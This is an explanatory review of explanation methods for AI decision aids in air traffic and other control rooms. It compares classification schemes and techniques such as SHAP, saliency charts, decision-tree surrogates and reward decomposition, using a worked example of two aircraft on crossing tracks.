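# Kinds of explanation for AI decision support in safety-critical control, and their limits

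## What does an AI decision aid do in a control room, and why would it need to explain itself?

An AI decision aid is a computer system that informs or advises the person running a physical process, called the operator, but leaves the decision to them. The process may be air traffic, a power grid, a rail network, a ship or a nuclear reactor. In air traffic control, the operator is called the controller. This work is considered safety-critical because a bad decision can kill people or black out a region.

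Many newer aids use machine learning. A training program adjusts a large set of numbers until the outputs score well on examples or in simulation, and nobody writes down the resulting rule. Explainable AI is research into making such outputs understandable to people. An explanation may describe what the aid did, predict what will happen or prescribe what to do, but its usefulness depends on what it is needed for.

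### The operator's task

A control room operator monitors a process that continues whether or not anyone acts. The operator has to anticipate problems, respond in time, and answer for the result. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues compared power grids, railways and air traffic in a workshop with the companies that run them. They found that operators in all three face similar decisions, with uncertain forecasts, conflicting goals, a very large number of possible actions, and a deadline.

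The Last Time To Decide is the moment by which an action must have taken effect, minus the time it needs to do so. Each action has its own deadline for deciding, and the slowest actions become unavailable first, so an operator who waits for better information has fewer options left.

Air traffic controllers try to prevent losses of separation between aircraft. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) gives the minimum separation that British trainees learn as 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Trainees also learn to work so that aircraft would stay separated even if the controller gave no further instructions. For example, if a pilot wants to climb through another aircraft's level, the controller may clear the climb only to 1,000 feet below that level.

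Operators in the other control rooms make similar decisions. A grid operator who sees a line heading for overload chooses between switching connections, changing power station output, limiting consumption and drawing on batteries. A rail dispatcher with a late train decides which other trains should slow down, take another route or change platform. The officer on a ship's bridge decides whether to turn or slow down for a vessel on a crossing course, and how early. A reactor operator who sees coolant pressure drift decides whether to correct it, reduce power or shut the reactor down.

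### An invented example: two aircraft on crossing tracks

In an invented example, aircraft A and B are flying at the same level on tracks that cross at right angles. Both fly at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. A has 80 miles to go before the crossing, and B has 84. They are 116 miles apart, and nothing on the radar screen looks urgent.

Will they pass safely if the controller does nothing? Call the starting distances a and b and the speeds vA and vB. After t minutes A has a − vA·t miles left to the crossing and B has b − vB·t. Because the tracks meet at a right angle, the distance d between the aircraft follows from Pythagoras:

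d² = (a − vA·t)² + (b − vB·t)²

This is smallest when t = (a·vA + b·vB) / (vA² + vB²). Putting that time back into the first line gives the closest approach:

closest approach = |a·vB − b·vA| / √(vA² + vB²)

With the numbers above, the minimum separation is |640 − 672| / √128 = 32 / 11.31 = 2.83 nautical miles. A and B are closest after 1,312 / 128 = 10.25 minutes, when A is 2 miles past the crossing and B is 2 miles short of it.

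This is a conflict, meaning a predicted loss of the minimum distance. The gap falls below 5 miles at about 9 minutes 53 seconds and stays there for about 44 seconds. The controller has to decide before then, early enough for the chosen manoeuvre to add the missing distance. Real traffic adds wind, pilots who answer late and other aircraft in the way, but leaving these out lets anyone check the answer.

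### Where an aid comes in

Software can help at several points between that radar picture and a spoken instruction. It can detect the problem by running the sum above for every pair of aircraft and marking the pairs that come too close. It can compare and rank ways to resolve the problem. Or it can go further and recommend one specific action, called an advisory, such as a turn that takes B behind A.

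Carvell and colleagues report that, after more than fifty years of research into automating air traffic control, the tools in use flag possible conflicts and predict flight paths but don't suggest actions. Three of the British organisations involved in that work (the air traffic service NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute) run Project Bluebird, which is trying to go further. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's software agents, which may one day help controllers by proposing changes of level or heading.

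Another type of aid is in use on power grids. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, describes GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. The tool shows staff a range of options with evidence for and against them, rather than a single recommendation that they could only accept or reject.

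On 21 September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration launched SMART, an $875 million decision aid that starts with three airports around Washington, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). Its users are traffic managers, who plan routes and schedules across the whole airspace, while controllers continue to keep aircraft apart. SMART is meant to cut delays and cancellations, with no claim to improve safety, and staff are supposed to review every suggestion before anyone acts on it, as FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports. "The machine never makes a decision," the head of the company that built it said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix* (2026). That seems a fair description of who holds the authority, but it leaves open how much a person really decides when given a finished answer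 that software has computed from some 200 data sources.

Control rooms have long had automation that acts alone, which is different from a decision aid. When an overloaded power line heats up and expands too far, protective equipment disconnects it without human approval. Railways are considering both arrangements, according to Mussi and colleagues. In the first, software detects a delay, chooses a new schedule and puts it into effect, while supervisors adjust only settings such as which trains get priority. In the second, dispatchers and software test each other's proposals before any take effect. Other arrangements fall in between, such as software that acts once a human consents, and regulators have their own scale for them.

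The same program may serve as either an automatic system or a decision aid. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes a design called Agent Mallard. It takes in every aircraft in a sector and those due within 15 minutes, and simulates the next hour. When it finds a conflict, it tries a standard manoeuvre and simulates again to check whether the manoeuvre has caused a new conflict with a third aircraft. Then it issues the instructions. If it gave the plan to a controller instead, it would be a decision aid. Either kind of system has to satisfy engineers and regulators before it enters service, but a decision aid must also give a working controller, within minutes, reasons to accept or reject its plan.

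### Why opacity matters more here than at a desk

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) describes a very small learned system that steers one simulated aircraft around a circular no-fly zone, with no other traffic. At each step it can turn 5 degrees left, turn 5 degrees right or hold its heading. It learned by trial and error, with rewards for reaching the target and penalties for entering the zone. The network that picks the turn has six inputs, two layers of 128 artificial neurons and three outputs. If the layers are connected in the usual way, it has about 17,800 adjustable numbers. Even with all of them printed out, nobody could tell why the aircraft turned left at a given moment.

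Such opacity hardly matters for many uses. If a program sorts photographs overnight, someone can check a sample in the morning, count the errors and decide whether the program is good enough. But the controller with A and B on the screen has less than ten minutes to notice, judge and act, while also attending to other aircraft.

The controller also cannot rely on the aid's record as the photograph sorter's owner can. Serious errors are rare, so an operator may work with an aid for months without seeing one. Once B has turned on the aid's advice, nobody can observe how close the two aircraft would have come. Arithmetic can settle this in the invented case, but real winds and pilots would leave some uncertainty. When results provide so little evidence of whether the advice was good, the operator has to rely more on the reasons for it.

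An operator must also be able to take over from the aid. Mussi and colleagues give the example of a grid operator who trusts an aid too much in an emergency and neglects the manual steps that would relieve an overloaded line, so that one failure sets off others. To step in, an operator must already know what is going on, which is called situation awareness. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by the American scientific advisory body, uses the engineer Mica Endsley's 1988 definition, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting where they will be in the near future. In the example of the two aircraft, the controller perceives both symbols with their altitudes and speeds, understands that the tracks cross at the same altitude, and projects that the aircraft will pass less than 3 miles apart in ten minutes.

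The review cites an analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies, across several fields, where situation awareness predicted performance. Situation awareness is also easy to lose. In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley (1995) identifies attention and working memory as the critical limits on it. An aid that shows only "turn B" gives the controller an action without the understanding behind it. A controller could follow such advisories for a whole shift, keep all traffic safely separated, and still know very little about the situation when the aid fails.

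All of this argues for explanation, but the same shortage of time makes explanations hard to use. Operators generally cannot absorb long explanations under high workload, according to the National Academies. The committee thinks that in fast-moving work, explanations mostly improve the operator's mental model, the working idea of how the system behaves, and so help with later decisions. For the current decision, operators would rely on a display that shows what the system is doing now. Some researchers doubt even that, and would move explanations to training beforehand or debriefing afterwards. The review treats the timing as an open research question. Procter and colleagues report from preliminary sessions that controllers who watched Falcon, one of the Bluebird agents, saw the benefit of having a complete plan for each aircraft on the screen but also found it a lot to interpret.

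### A basic vocabulary of explanation

Some models have a built-in explanation for each output. Hawk, the other Bluebird agent, follows a decision tree, a branching set of if-then rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts. The branch that led to a turn explains it. A learned network has no such rules to read, so researchers apply a separate method after it produces an output, which gives a post-hoc explanation. Mehmeti and colleagues calculated how much their network's best score changes when each input changes slightly, and showed the results in a bar chart.

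Built-in explanation may be the best choice for a control room, but it has had drawbacks. Simple models may predict less well than deep networks. Kent and colleagues add that rule-based agents are easy to read but rarely use simulation to check whether a standard manoeuvre is safe in the case at hand. Mallard is designed to be easy to read and to run those checks, but so far its developers have tried it only in simplified scenarios and walkthroughs with controllers.

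An explanation can also cover one output or the whole model. "B should turn because it would pass 2.83 miles from A" explains a single advisory, which is what the controller needs in the tenth minute. An engineer deciding whether the aid may enter service needs a general rule, such as "The aid always turns the aircraft that will reach the crossing second."

The hardest distinction is between faithfulness and plausibility. A faithful explanation is true of the computation that produced the output, while a plausible one convinces its reader, whether or not it is true. Any explanation short enough to use leaves things out, but it is still faithful if what it includes is true. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which deals with a simulated copy of British airspace, calls for AI agents to explain their plans with enough accuracy and fidelity, but says that showing an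 assessor every branch of a decision tree in real time is neither helpful nor practical. It suggests marking the aircraft that influenced the decision.

Suppose the aid advises a turn for B and the screen reads "conflict with A, 2.83 miles". The conflict is real, but suppose the network has only learned to turn any aircraft on B's route at that level, because such aircraft were usually in conflict during training. The explanation is then plausible but unfaithful. The aid will recommend the turn even when A is absent, and it may give no advice about a conflict on another route. The controller would have no warning of either failure. Studies that the National Academies cite suggest that this is a practical concern, because explanations can make people rely too heavily on automation even when the explanations contain no meaningful new information.

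An explanation can also be faithful but fail to persuade. Hawk marked one aircraft as relevant traffic because a faster one was catching up with it from behind. The marking was faithful if it reflected Hawk's actual rule, as the developers' description implies. The controllers were not persuaded, and they had good reason, because the difference in speed was 12 knots and the faster aircraft would need 25 minutes to gain 5 miles.

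## What kinds of explanation can it give?

A controller deciding whether to turn aircraft B may want to know why B should turn and not A, what happens if B stays on course, and what happens if the aid is wrong. Each question needs a different kind of explanation, and researchers have classified these kinds in several ways. *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and eXplainable AI in Air Traffic* (Degas, Islam and colleagues, 2022) proposes a scheme specifically for air traffic, called the DPP model after its three levels: descriptive, predictive and prescriptive.

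### The three levels

A descriptive explanation describes an AI algorithm or its outputs. It answers "why?" and helps the user understand the machine. Examples include "B should turn because it would pass 2.83 miles from A" and a general account of how the decision aid picks which aircraft to turn.

A predictive explanation describes how the algorithm would behave if someone changed the input or the system. It answers "what if?" and "why not?" questions. The controller might ask whether the aid would still turn B if B were flying 2,000 feet higher, or why it didn't turn A.

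A prescriptive explanation answers the question "how to?" It detects an error or unwanted behaviour in the algorithm and gives a way to overcome it. Suppose the aid keeps advising turns for aircraft that are already 2,000 feet apart vertically. A prescriptive explanation would identify the fault, perhaps an altitude feed that has stopped updating, and include instructions for staff to switch to another feed.

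Degas and colleagues argue that each level depends on the one below. Recommending a switch of feed makes sense only if someone predicts that it would stop the needless turns. The staff can follow that prediction only if they already know that the aid uses altitude to decide whether aircraft are in conflict.

### Where the levels came from

The framework came from a literature review by Degas and colleagues, who searched three transport journals and two air traffic conferences for work on AI published between 2010 and the end of 2021. Their first search found 778 articles, of which 100 matched the word stem "predict" and three matched "explain". After screening, they read 366 articles in full and kept 257.

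They then sorted these by what the AI was for: predicting something about flights or airports, optimising or automating traffic, analysing past traffic, or simulating it. Only the prediction papers clearly dealt with explanation, mostly as a side issue in work on landing and take-off times, though one study of accident risk made it the main goal. The papers closest to the controller's own problem, those on avoiding conflicts, fall under optimisation and so offered essentially nothing on explanation.

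Degas and colleagues list 46 explanation methods from general research on explainable AI, of which 27 had been used for prediction tasks and only 11 for optimisation or automation. They concluded that these methods are mainly descriptive. Some had a predictive element, usually a measure of how much the output changes when one input changes.

The review is good evidence that explanation was missing from air traffic research up to 2021, before work such as the Bluebird agents and Mehmeti and colleagues' bar charts. It is weaker evidence that explanations come in exactly three levels, because the levels are the reviewers' own synthesis of what users would need. The reviewers illustrated the levels with an imagined scenario and did not test them on controllers.

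### A level change in 2030

The scenario is set in 2030, when everyone in aviation has explainable AI. A controller's screen flashes a warning that two aircraft will come too close in "X minutes". The controller moves one aircraft to a different level and the danger passes, but that aircraft now reaches its destination in the peak landing hour. Several other aircraft have to wait in holding patterns, take-offs and landings are delayed, and controllers, pilots and ground staff have more work.

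Better explanations could have helped at each step. With descriptive information, the controller would know that the flight plan has to change because of a collision risk. Predictive information would show, before the controller acts, that the level change will congest the airport. Prescriptive information would include a solution that avoids both problems, such as changing the route instead of the level, and the reasons for it. That solution would give the most weight to safety but also account for weather, workload, cost and the environment.

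With predictions alone, the controller has to think of each option and try it out. A prescription supplies an option immediately, which matters when there are only a few minutes to act.

The scenario also illustrates a difficulty with advisories. A manoeuvre that works for two aircraft can cause problems elsewhere in the network, and a controller responsible for one piece of airspace may have no view of the airport where those problems will appear.

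### Two meanings of "predictive" and "prescriptive"

The scenario doesn't match the definitions. *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and eXplainable AI in Air Traffic* defines a predictive explanation as one about what the algorithm will do, but the prediction in the scenario is about what the traffic will do.

Predictions about the aid's advice need different evidence from predictions about the flight. Anyone can check the statement "If B were 2,000 feet higher, the aid would not advise a turn" by running the aid again with the new altitude. The statement "If B climbs, it will land in the busy hour" depends on the wind, other flights and the airport's capacity, and nobody can confirm it until B arrives. An aid could get one right and the other wrong. A flight simulator could make the second prediction even if there were no AI aid to explain.

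The meaning of "prescriptive" shifts in the same way. The term is defined as a remedy for a faulty algorithm, but the algorithm in the scenario is not faulty, and the prescription is a new route for an aircraft, which is an advisory with reasons attached. A remedy for a faulty altitude feed would go to engineers, who might have days to apply it, while the new route goes to a controller who has minutes.

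Meeting the definition is also much harder than doing what the scenario requires. If an aid could reliably detect its own errors, its designers could usually have it correct them before showing anything to the controller. A prescriptive explanation as defined probably needs a separate monitor, with its own data, to detect errors the aid misses.

Two years later, the same team restated the levels in a way that mixed the two meanings. Hurter, Degas and colleagues wrote in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* that prescription lets users "take corrective actions in response to potential AI errors or recommendations". This combines correcting an error with acting on a recommendation, which are different things.

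Hurter and colleagues said they could only aim at the descriptive level for now, and they tested three displays with controllers on that basis. But one display, the storyboard, included a less efficient alternative plan and a "limit solution", which showed what the controller would have to do if the plan did not start straight away. In the 2030 scenario, such information about what would otherwise happen to the traffic is classed as predictive. The simplest display showed new flight paths and the instructions to give, in order. Hurter and colleagues say this is not an explanation in itself, but it includes the recommended action required at the scenario's prescriptive level.

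"Why not?" questions are also hard to classify. Degas and colleagues put them at the predictive level, but someone who asks "Why didn't it turn A?" wants a reason, just like someone who asks "Why did it turn B?" The confusion arises because the aid may need a prediction to find that reason, which it can get by planning again with A turning instead and comparing the two results.

The kind of explanation matters a great deal to whoever has to check that the answer is right, even if it may not seem to matter to a controller who just wants a usable answer.

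### What the explanation is about

Separating the kind of explanation from its subject clears up much of the confusion. The subject can be the whole model, one output, the world (here, the aircraft, the weather and the airports), or an action the operator might take.

An aid can describe the world and possible actions as well as itself. "The tracks cross at the same level" describes the world, and would be true even if the aid didn't exist. "A turn behind A takes B off its direct route" describes an action.

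Predictions also vary by subject. An engineer may want to know how the model will behave when radar data are missing, while the controller wants to know where B will be in ten minutes. Prescriptions are more restricted because somebody has to be able to carry them out. They can include the controller turning B or the engineer repairing the radar feed, but not a change in the wind.

Naming the subject of an explanation also shows what evidence is needed to check it. A claim about the aid has to be checked by testing the aid, a claim about the traffic by comparing it with real flights, and a recommended action by comparing it with the other actions available.

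### A model from military robotics

The US Army Research Laboratory had already developed a different three-level scheme for people who supervise unmanned vehicles. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) is about agents, meaning software that makes plans and may carry them out. It defines transparency as how well an interface lets an operator understand the agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning.

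The first level covers the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. The second covers its reasoning and the constraints it considered. The third covers what it expects to happen, including the likely consequences, the chance of success and the uncertainty. A briefing on the National Academies website restates these levels as questions an operator might ask: what is going on and what is the agent trying to achieve, why is it doing that, and what should I expect to happen?

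For aircraft A and B, a display built on this model would show the proposed turn for B at level 1. Level 2 might add the predicted gap and a third aircraft that prevents A from turning. Level 3 would show the separation expected after the turn, with a margin for wind.

An agent can also show its reasons visually. Chen and colleagues describe a proposed map on which vehicles that can reach the target sooner have larger icons, and those better equipped for the task have more solid ones. If the agent passes over the closest vehicle, the operator can see at a glance that the vehicle lacks the right equipment.

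Chen and colleagues based the structure of their model on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, which describe what a person knows about the whole situation. The model's own levels describe only what the interface shows about the agent, so a controller might understand the aid perfectly and still miss an aircraft that the aid has left out.

Chen and colleagues also disagree with the idea of a ladder. They say that transparency may not need all three levels, and that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome. Degas and colleagues say that prediction depends on description, but the proposed action is itself a description of the aid's output. A controller can judge "Turn B, and it will pass safely behind A" without knowing how the aid chose the turn. So prediction depends on description if "description" means stating what the aid proposes,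 but not if it means giving the reasons.

Chen and colleagues' model has no prescriptive level. It puts the recommended action at level 1, and the other levels help the operator to judge that action. This seems the clearer arrangement, since a recommendation needs an explanation and doesn't provide one by itself. The model also gives uncertainty a definite place. Degas and colleagues say that users need a warning when a prediction may be false, but their three definitions don't mention uncertainty.

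Chen and colleagues don't expect transparency to make people trust an agent more, since showing that an agent is unreliable should reduce trust. They also expect more information on the screen to increase the operator's workload unless the display is designed to limit it.

None of the model's levels covers what the agent would have done with different inputs, although Chen and colleagues want operators to be able to compare solutions in a "what if" mode. The levels also don't cover what to do when the agent fails. A 2018 update, *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, adds transparency from human to agent, for agents that work more like teammates than tools. An air traffic aid would need this if, for example, the controller had already promised aircraft A a direct route and the aid was about to propose turning the aircraft.

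### Lists of users' questions

Another approach starts with the questions users might ask. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) does this for post-hoc explanation, matching each available method to the questions it can answer. It draws on an earlier list by Lim and Dey, who collected questions from the public about software that adapts to its surroundings.

The result has nine categories. Four are familiar: how the system works, why it gave this output, why it didn't give another, and what it would do if something changed. Three more cover the training data, the outputs and the performance. The last two are more unusual. "How to be that" covers the changes, usually the smallest ones, that would produce a different output, and "how to still be this" covers how much could change without affecting the output.

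It is dangerous to treat a "how to be that" answer as advice in a control room, even though it sounds like advice. Suppose, as before, that the aid has only learned to turn any aircraft on B's route at that level. Moving B's track a mile to one side might then be enough to stop the advisory, so the answer would be correct about the aid, but the aircraft would still pass too close.

Liao and colleagues tried out their list in interviews with 20 designers and user experience specialists at IBM, and added questions that came up there. Because the list started from what algorithms could already answer, it is more useful to an engineer choosing a method than for finding out what a controller needs. A controller may need to ask "What should I do about these two aircraft?", which is not a question about a classifier.

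*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) pays more attention to users' goals and lists ten questions that prompt people to seek an explanation. Someone who asks "What will it do next?" wants the system to be predictable enough to trust. Someone who asks "What do I do if it gets it wrong?" or "How do I avoid the failure modes?" wants to prevent or limit mistakes. Prescriptive explanations, as Degas and colleagues define them, answer these last two questions. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) has a similar list and notes that a complete explanation would have to answer every question on it, which might be possible in a training course but is hardly possible while two aircraft are converging.

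*Explanation Ontology* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2020) lists nine types of explanation, drawn from the literature, for designers of AI systems. It separates counterfactual explanations, which describe what the system would have recommended given other inputs, from simulation-based ones, which describe what would happen if someone followed the recommendation. The term "predictive" doesn't clearly separate these two types. The paper also distinguishes explanations by the support they offer, such as similar past cases, scientific studies or statistics. An aid might justify turning B by showing earlier crossings where the same manoeuvre worked, and neither three-level scheme has a separate category for this kind of explanation.

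Chari and colleagues examined which types of explanation clinicians needed when using a prototype for diabetes care. More than half the time, they needed either an everyday explanation, based on general knowledge and experience, or a contextual one, based on the wider circumstances of the case. Controllers may need similar explanations, but they have far less time than a clinician planning treatment.

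None of these schemes began with a record of what controllers ask while working traffic. Such a record would be a better starting point. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a study in which participants watched animations of plans and wrote down their questions, which the researchers then sorted into types. Researchers could collect controllers' questions the same way, using recorded traffic and an aid's proposed solutions.

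The table below takes eight questions that a controller might ask about A and B, and shows where four of the schemes put them.

| Controller's question | Subject | Degas and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Liao and colleagues | Hoffman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How does the aid choose which aircraft to turn? | Model | Descriptive | Level 2 | How | How does it work? |
| Why turn B? | Output | Descriptive | Level 2 | Why | What did it just do? |
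| Why not turn A? | Output | Predictive | Level 2, as a trade-off | Why not | Why didn't it do z? |
| Would it still advise this if B were higher? | Output | Predictive, by definition | No place | What if | What would it have done if x were different? |
| What will happen if B turns? | World | Predictive, in the scenario | Level 3 | No place | No place |
| How likely is the turn to work? | World | No place | Level 3 | Performance, but only of the model overall | No place |
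| What should I do about A and B? | Operator's action | Prescriptive, in the scenario | Level 1, as a proposed action | No place | No place |
| What do I do if the aid is wrong? | Operator's action | Prescriptive, by definition | No place | No place | What do I do if it gets it wrong? |

Liao and colleagues cover the aid's behaviour in the most detail but say little about the traffic. Only Chen and colleagues clearly include the chance that the turn will work. Their model seems the best of the four for designing a controller's screen, because it combines a proposed action with its reasons, its expected result and the uncertainty. The screen's designers would still need to add an answer to the last question in the table, which only Degas and colleagues and Hoffman and colleagues include. A controller who learns in the ninth minute that the aid has been using an old position for A needs to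 know at once whether to ignore this one advisory or stop using the aid altogether.

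## How can it describe what it did and why?

A controller who asks why B should turn could get an answer about the data that went into the aid, the rule the aid followed, or the goals it weighed against each other. All three are descriptive explanations. Most methods for producing them are post-hoc, but a few require engineers to build the aid differently from the start.

### Dividing a score among the inputs

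Feature attribution divides the credit for one model output among the inputs. A common way to set the shares is the Shapley value, a method from a 1953 game theory paper for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), treats the inputs as the team and the model's output as the winnings.

Suppose the aid includes a model that estimates the risk of a conflict from B's speed and heading. With neither input it returns 0.10, the average for all traffic. It returns 0.20 with the speed alone, 0.40 with the heading alone and 0.80 with both. How much of the rise from 0.10 to 0.80 is due to the heading?

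The heading's contribution depends on which input is added first. If the heading is added first, it raises the risk by 0.30, from 0.10 to 0.40. If the speed is added first, the heading then raises the risk by 0.60, from 0.20 to 0.80. The heading's Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 0.45. The speed adds 0.40 in the first case and 0.10 in the second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The two values add up to the total rise of 0.70.

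For any number of inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here F is the set of all inputs, and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in S, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i, which is one half for each subset in the example. The second bracket is how much adding i to S changes the output.

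Lundberg and Lee proved that only this division meets three conditions. The shares and the starting value must add up to the output. A missing input must get a share of zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, that input's share must not fall.

Each extra input doubles the number of subsets. Six inputs have 64 subsets and twenty have more than a million, so most programs estimate the shares from a sample.

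A harder problem is how to handle a missing input, since most models can't run with a gap in their data. The program has to fill the gap with values from other flights and average the results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes two ways to choose these values. The program can draw them from all flights, or only from flights that match the known inputs. The two methods give different Shapley values unless the inputs are independent, which is rare in flight data. Drawing from all flights might pair a cruising speed of 480 knots with an altitude of 2,000 feet, so the explanation depends partly on how the model scores traffic that never occurs. Drawing only from matching flights avoids this but makes the average harder to estimate.

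Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), engineers at the train manufacturer Alstom, raise the same problem for railways in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They discuss a model that predicts from nine features whether a passenger will choose an express or a local train. In a SHAP chart, longer trips appear to push the prediction towards the express. But the features are probably correlated, so the chart may misrepresent how the model reached its predictions.

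In the two-input example, the controller would see a bar of 0.45 for heading and one of 0.25 for speed. The bars don't show which way to turn B, how far, or whether slowing it down would help. Sarpong and Commey warn against reading attributions as causal effects, because the credit an input gets doesn't show what would happen if someone changed that input.

The bars also depend on the starting point. If the program compared B with other crossing traffic, whose average risk might be 0.60, the shares would add up to 0.20 instead of 0.70, even though neither B nor the model had changed.

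The bars also don't show how the inputs work together. Heading alone adds 0.30 and speed alone adds 0.10. The other 0.30 of the rise appears only when the model has both, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them. A different model that returned 0.55 for heading alone and 0.35 for speed alone would have no joint effect, but its bars would be the same.

### Sensitivity charts for a learned aid

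For the system that steers around a no-fly zone, Mehmeti and colleagues used a cheaper measure, the sensitivity of the network's best score to each input. The score for an action, called a Q-value, estimates the total future reward from taking that action. Their explanation layer takes the highest score and calculates its gradient:

saliency = ∂Q_max / ∂s

where s stands for the six inputs: the aircraft's two map coordinates, its heading, its distance to the target, and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. The program scales the results and draws them as bars at each step of the flight.

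The map was 40 nautical miles square, with a zone of 5-mile radius in the middle. The aircraft started at the top and had to reach the bottom. Mehmeti and colleagues report one sample flight of about 315 steps, in which the aircraft arrived without entering the zone. The bars for the zone's coordinates were tallest around steps 150 to 200, as the aircraft passed close by. After that, the distance to the target had the tallest bars. The researchers interpret this as the system shifting its priority from safety to reaching its goal.

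There are two reasons to doubt that reading. First, the zone apparently never moved, so the network received the same two coordinates throughout training and could not learn what a change in them would mean. Its sensitivity to them may come as much from its random starting weights as from anything it learned about the zone. Second, the chart explains the highest score, but the choice depends on the differences between scores. An input that raised the scores for left, right and straight ahead equally would get a tall bar without affecting the turn.

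The evaluation leaves most practical questions open. No controllers saw the charts, and the tests included no other traffic or second zone. The researchers didn't compare their charts with SHAP or any other method. Their introduction lists a breakdown of the reward as a planned addition and their conclusion lists it as a tool they used, but the results contain only the flight path and the saliency charts. They call the approach preliminary, and it is best taken as a demonstration that such charts are possible.

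### Why an attribution may be no use to an operator

Factories have a similar problem. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026) reviews research on systems that monitor workers and adapt their tasks. It argues that methods such as SHAP make sense to data scientists but rarely give people on the factory floor anything they can act on.

Pereira and colleagues' main example is a system that Mohapatra and colleagues tested on 43 manufacturing workers. Wearable sensors recorded heart activity, skin temperature and movement, and a model estimated each worker's fatigue. SHAP showed that the strongest predictors were how fast the chest rotated and the maximum heart rate. A dashboard displayed the worker's physical signs and a continuous fatigue score. But a supervisor who learns that chest rotation raised the score still doesn't know whether to move the worker, slow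 the line or change the workstation. Pereira and colleagues want the system to give an instruction instead, such as to lower the bench so the worker doesn't have to reach overhead.

The same attribution can be useful to a data scientist, who can change the model, while the supervisor can change only the work. Mohapatra and colleagues found that a model trained on one demographic group did much worse on others, and the share attributed to each sensor might help find the one responsible.

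Better wording alone wouldn't turn the attribution into an instruction, because "maximum heart rate" doesn't refer to a bench. The software would also need to represent the workstation and estimate how changing it would affect fatigue, which SHAP doesn't do. Similarly, the aid can't convert "heading 0.45" into "turn B right" unless it also works out where B would go. Pereira and colleagues surveyed the literature, with a core of 39 papers, and tested no operators themselves, so they argue for their claim about what workers can use without having measured it.

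### Copying the aid into simpler rules

An operator may find a rule easier to use than a list of shares. A surrogate, which is a simple model fitted to the behaviour of a complicated one, can provide such a rule. LIME, one of the methods that Lundberg and Lee analyse, fits a surrogate to a single case. It creates many inputs similar to the current one, runs the original model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the closest inputs. For B, the formula might show that each degree of turn to the right lowers the risk score slightly. Unlike a Shapley share, this tells the operator which way the score would move if the turn changed, but it holds only for small changes from the present situation.

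A surrogate can also approximate a whole policy, the rule by which a system picks an action in every situation. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced VIPER, a method that fits a decision tree to a trained network. A later extension, *MAVIPER* (2022), describes the steps. The program runs the current tree in a simulator and records every situation it encounters. It then finds what the network would have done in each one, adds these actions to the data from earlier rounds and fits a new tree. After many rounds, it keeps the best tree.

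The program trains the tree on situations that the tree itself gets into, because the tree makes mistakes that the network wouldn't. If the tree turns B too late, it needs examples of what to do next, and the network's own flights may not contain any. VIPER also uses the network's Q-values to give more weight to situations where a wrong action would have serious consequences.

The controller would see one branch of the tree. For the two aircraft, it might read "same level, predicted gap under 5 miles, B reaches the crossing second, so turn B." That is quick to read and easy to compare with the radar screen.

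But the branch may not be the network's reason. *MoËT* (2019) distinguishes a tree's performance (how much reward it earns) from its fidelity (how closely it follows the original policy). If the aid turned B, a tree that turned A might also keep traffic safe, and so perform well, but it would wrongly describe what the aid does.

Average agreement can also be misleading. Suppose an aid runs through 10,000 moments of simulated traffic and issues an advisory in 300 of them. A tree that always recommended doing nothing would agree with the aid 97% of the time without explaining a single advisory. Engineers should therefore check agreement at the moments when the aid issued an advisory, especially in rare kinds of conflict.

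Larger trees can copy a network more closely but are harder to read. A tree with six levels of yes-or-no questions can have 64 endings, and one with ten levels can have 1,024. A controller reads only one branch at a time, but an engineer checking the whole policy has to read them all. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER produces much smaller trees than an earlier method, though not the best possible trees for their size.

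### Splitting the expected reward

Some explanations start from the system's goals. A system trained by reinforcement learning may have a Q-value of −10 for turning B and −19 for turning A. The controller can tell that turning B scored better, but not whether that was because it was safer or because it saved time. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, solve this by having the system learn a separate value for each type of reward. For an air traffic aid, the sum might be

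Q(s, a) = Q_safety(s, a) + Q_delay(s, a) + Q_instructions(s, a)

where s is the traffic situation and a is the action. The designers have to choose these parts before training. To explain a choice, the program subtracts the values for one action from those for the other, part by part. With invented numbers:

| Part of the reward | Turn B | Turn A | Advantage of turning B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | −2 | −12 | +10 |
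| Delay | −6 | −3 | −3 |
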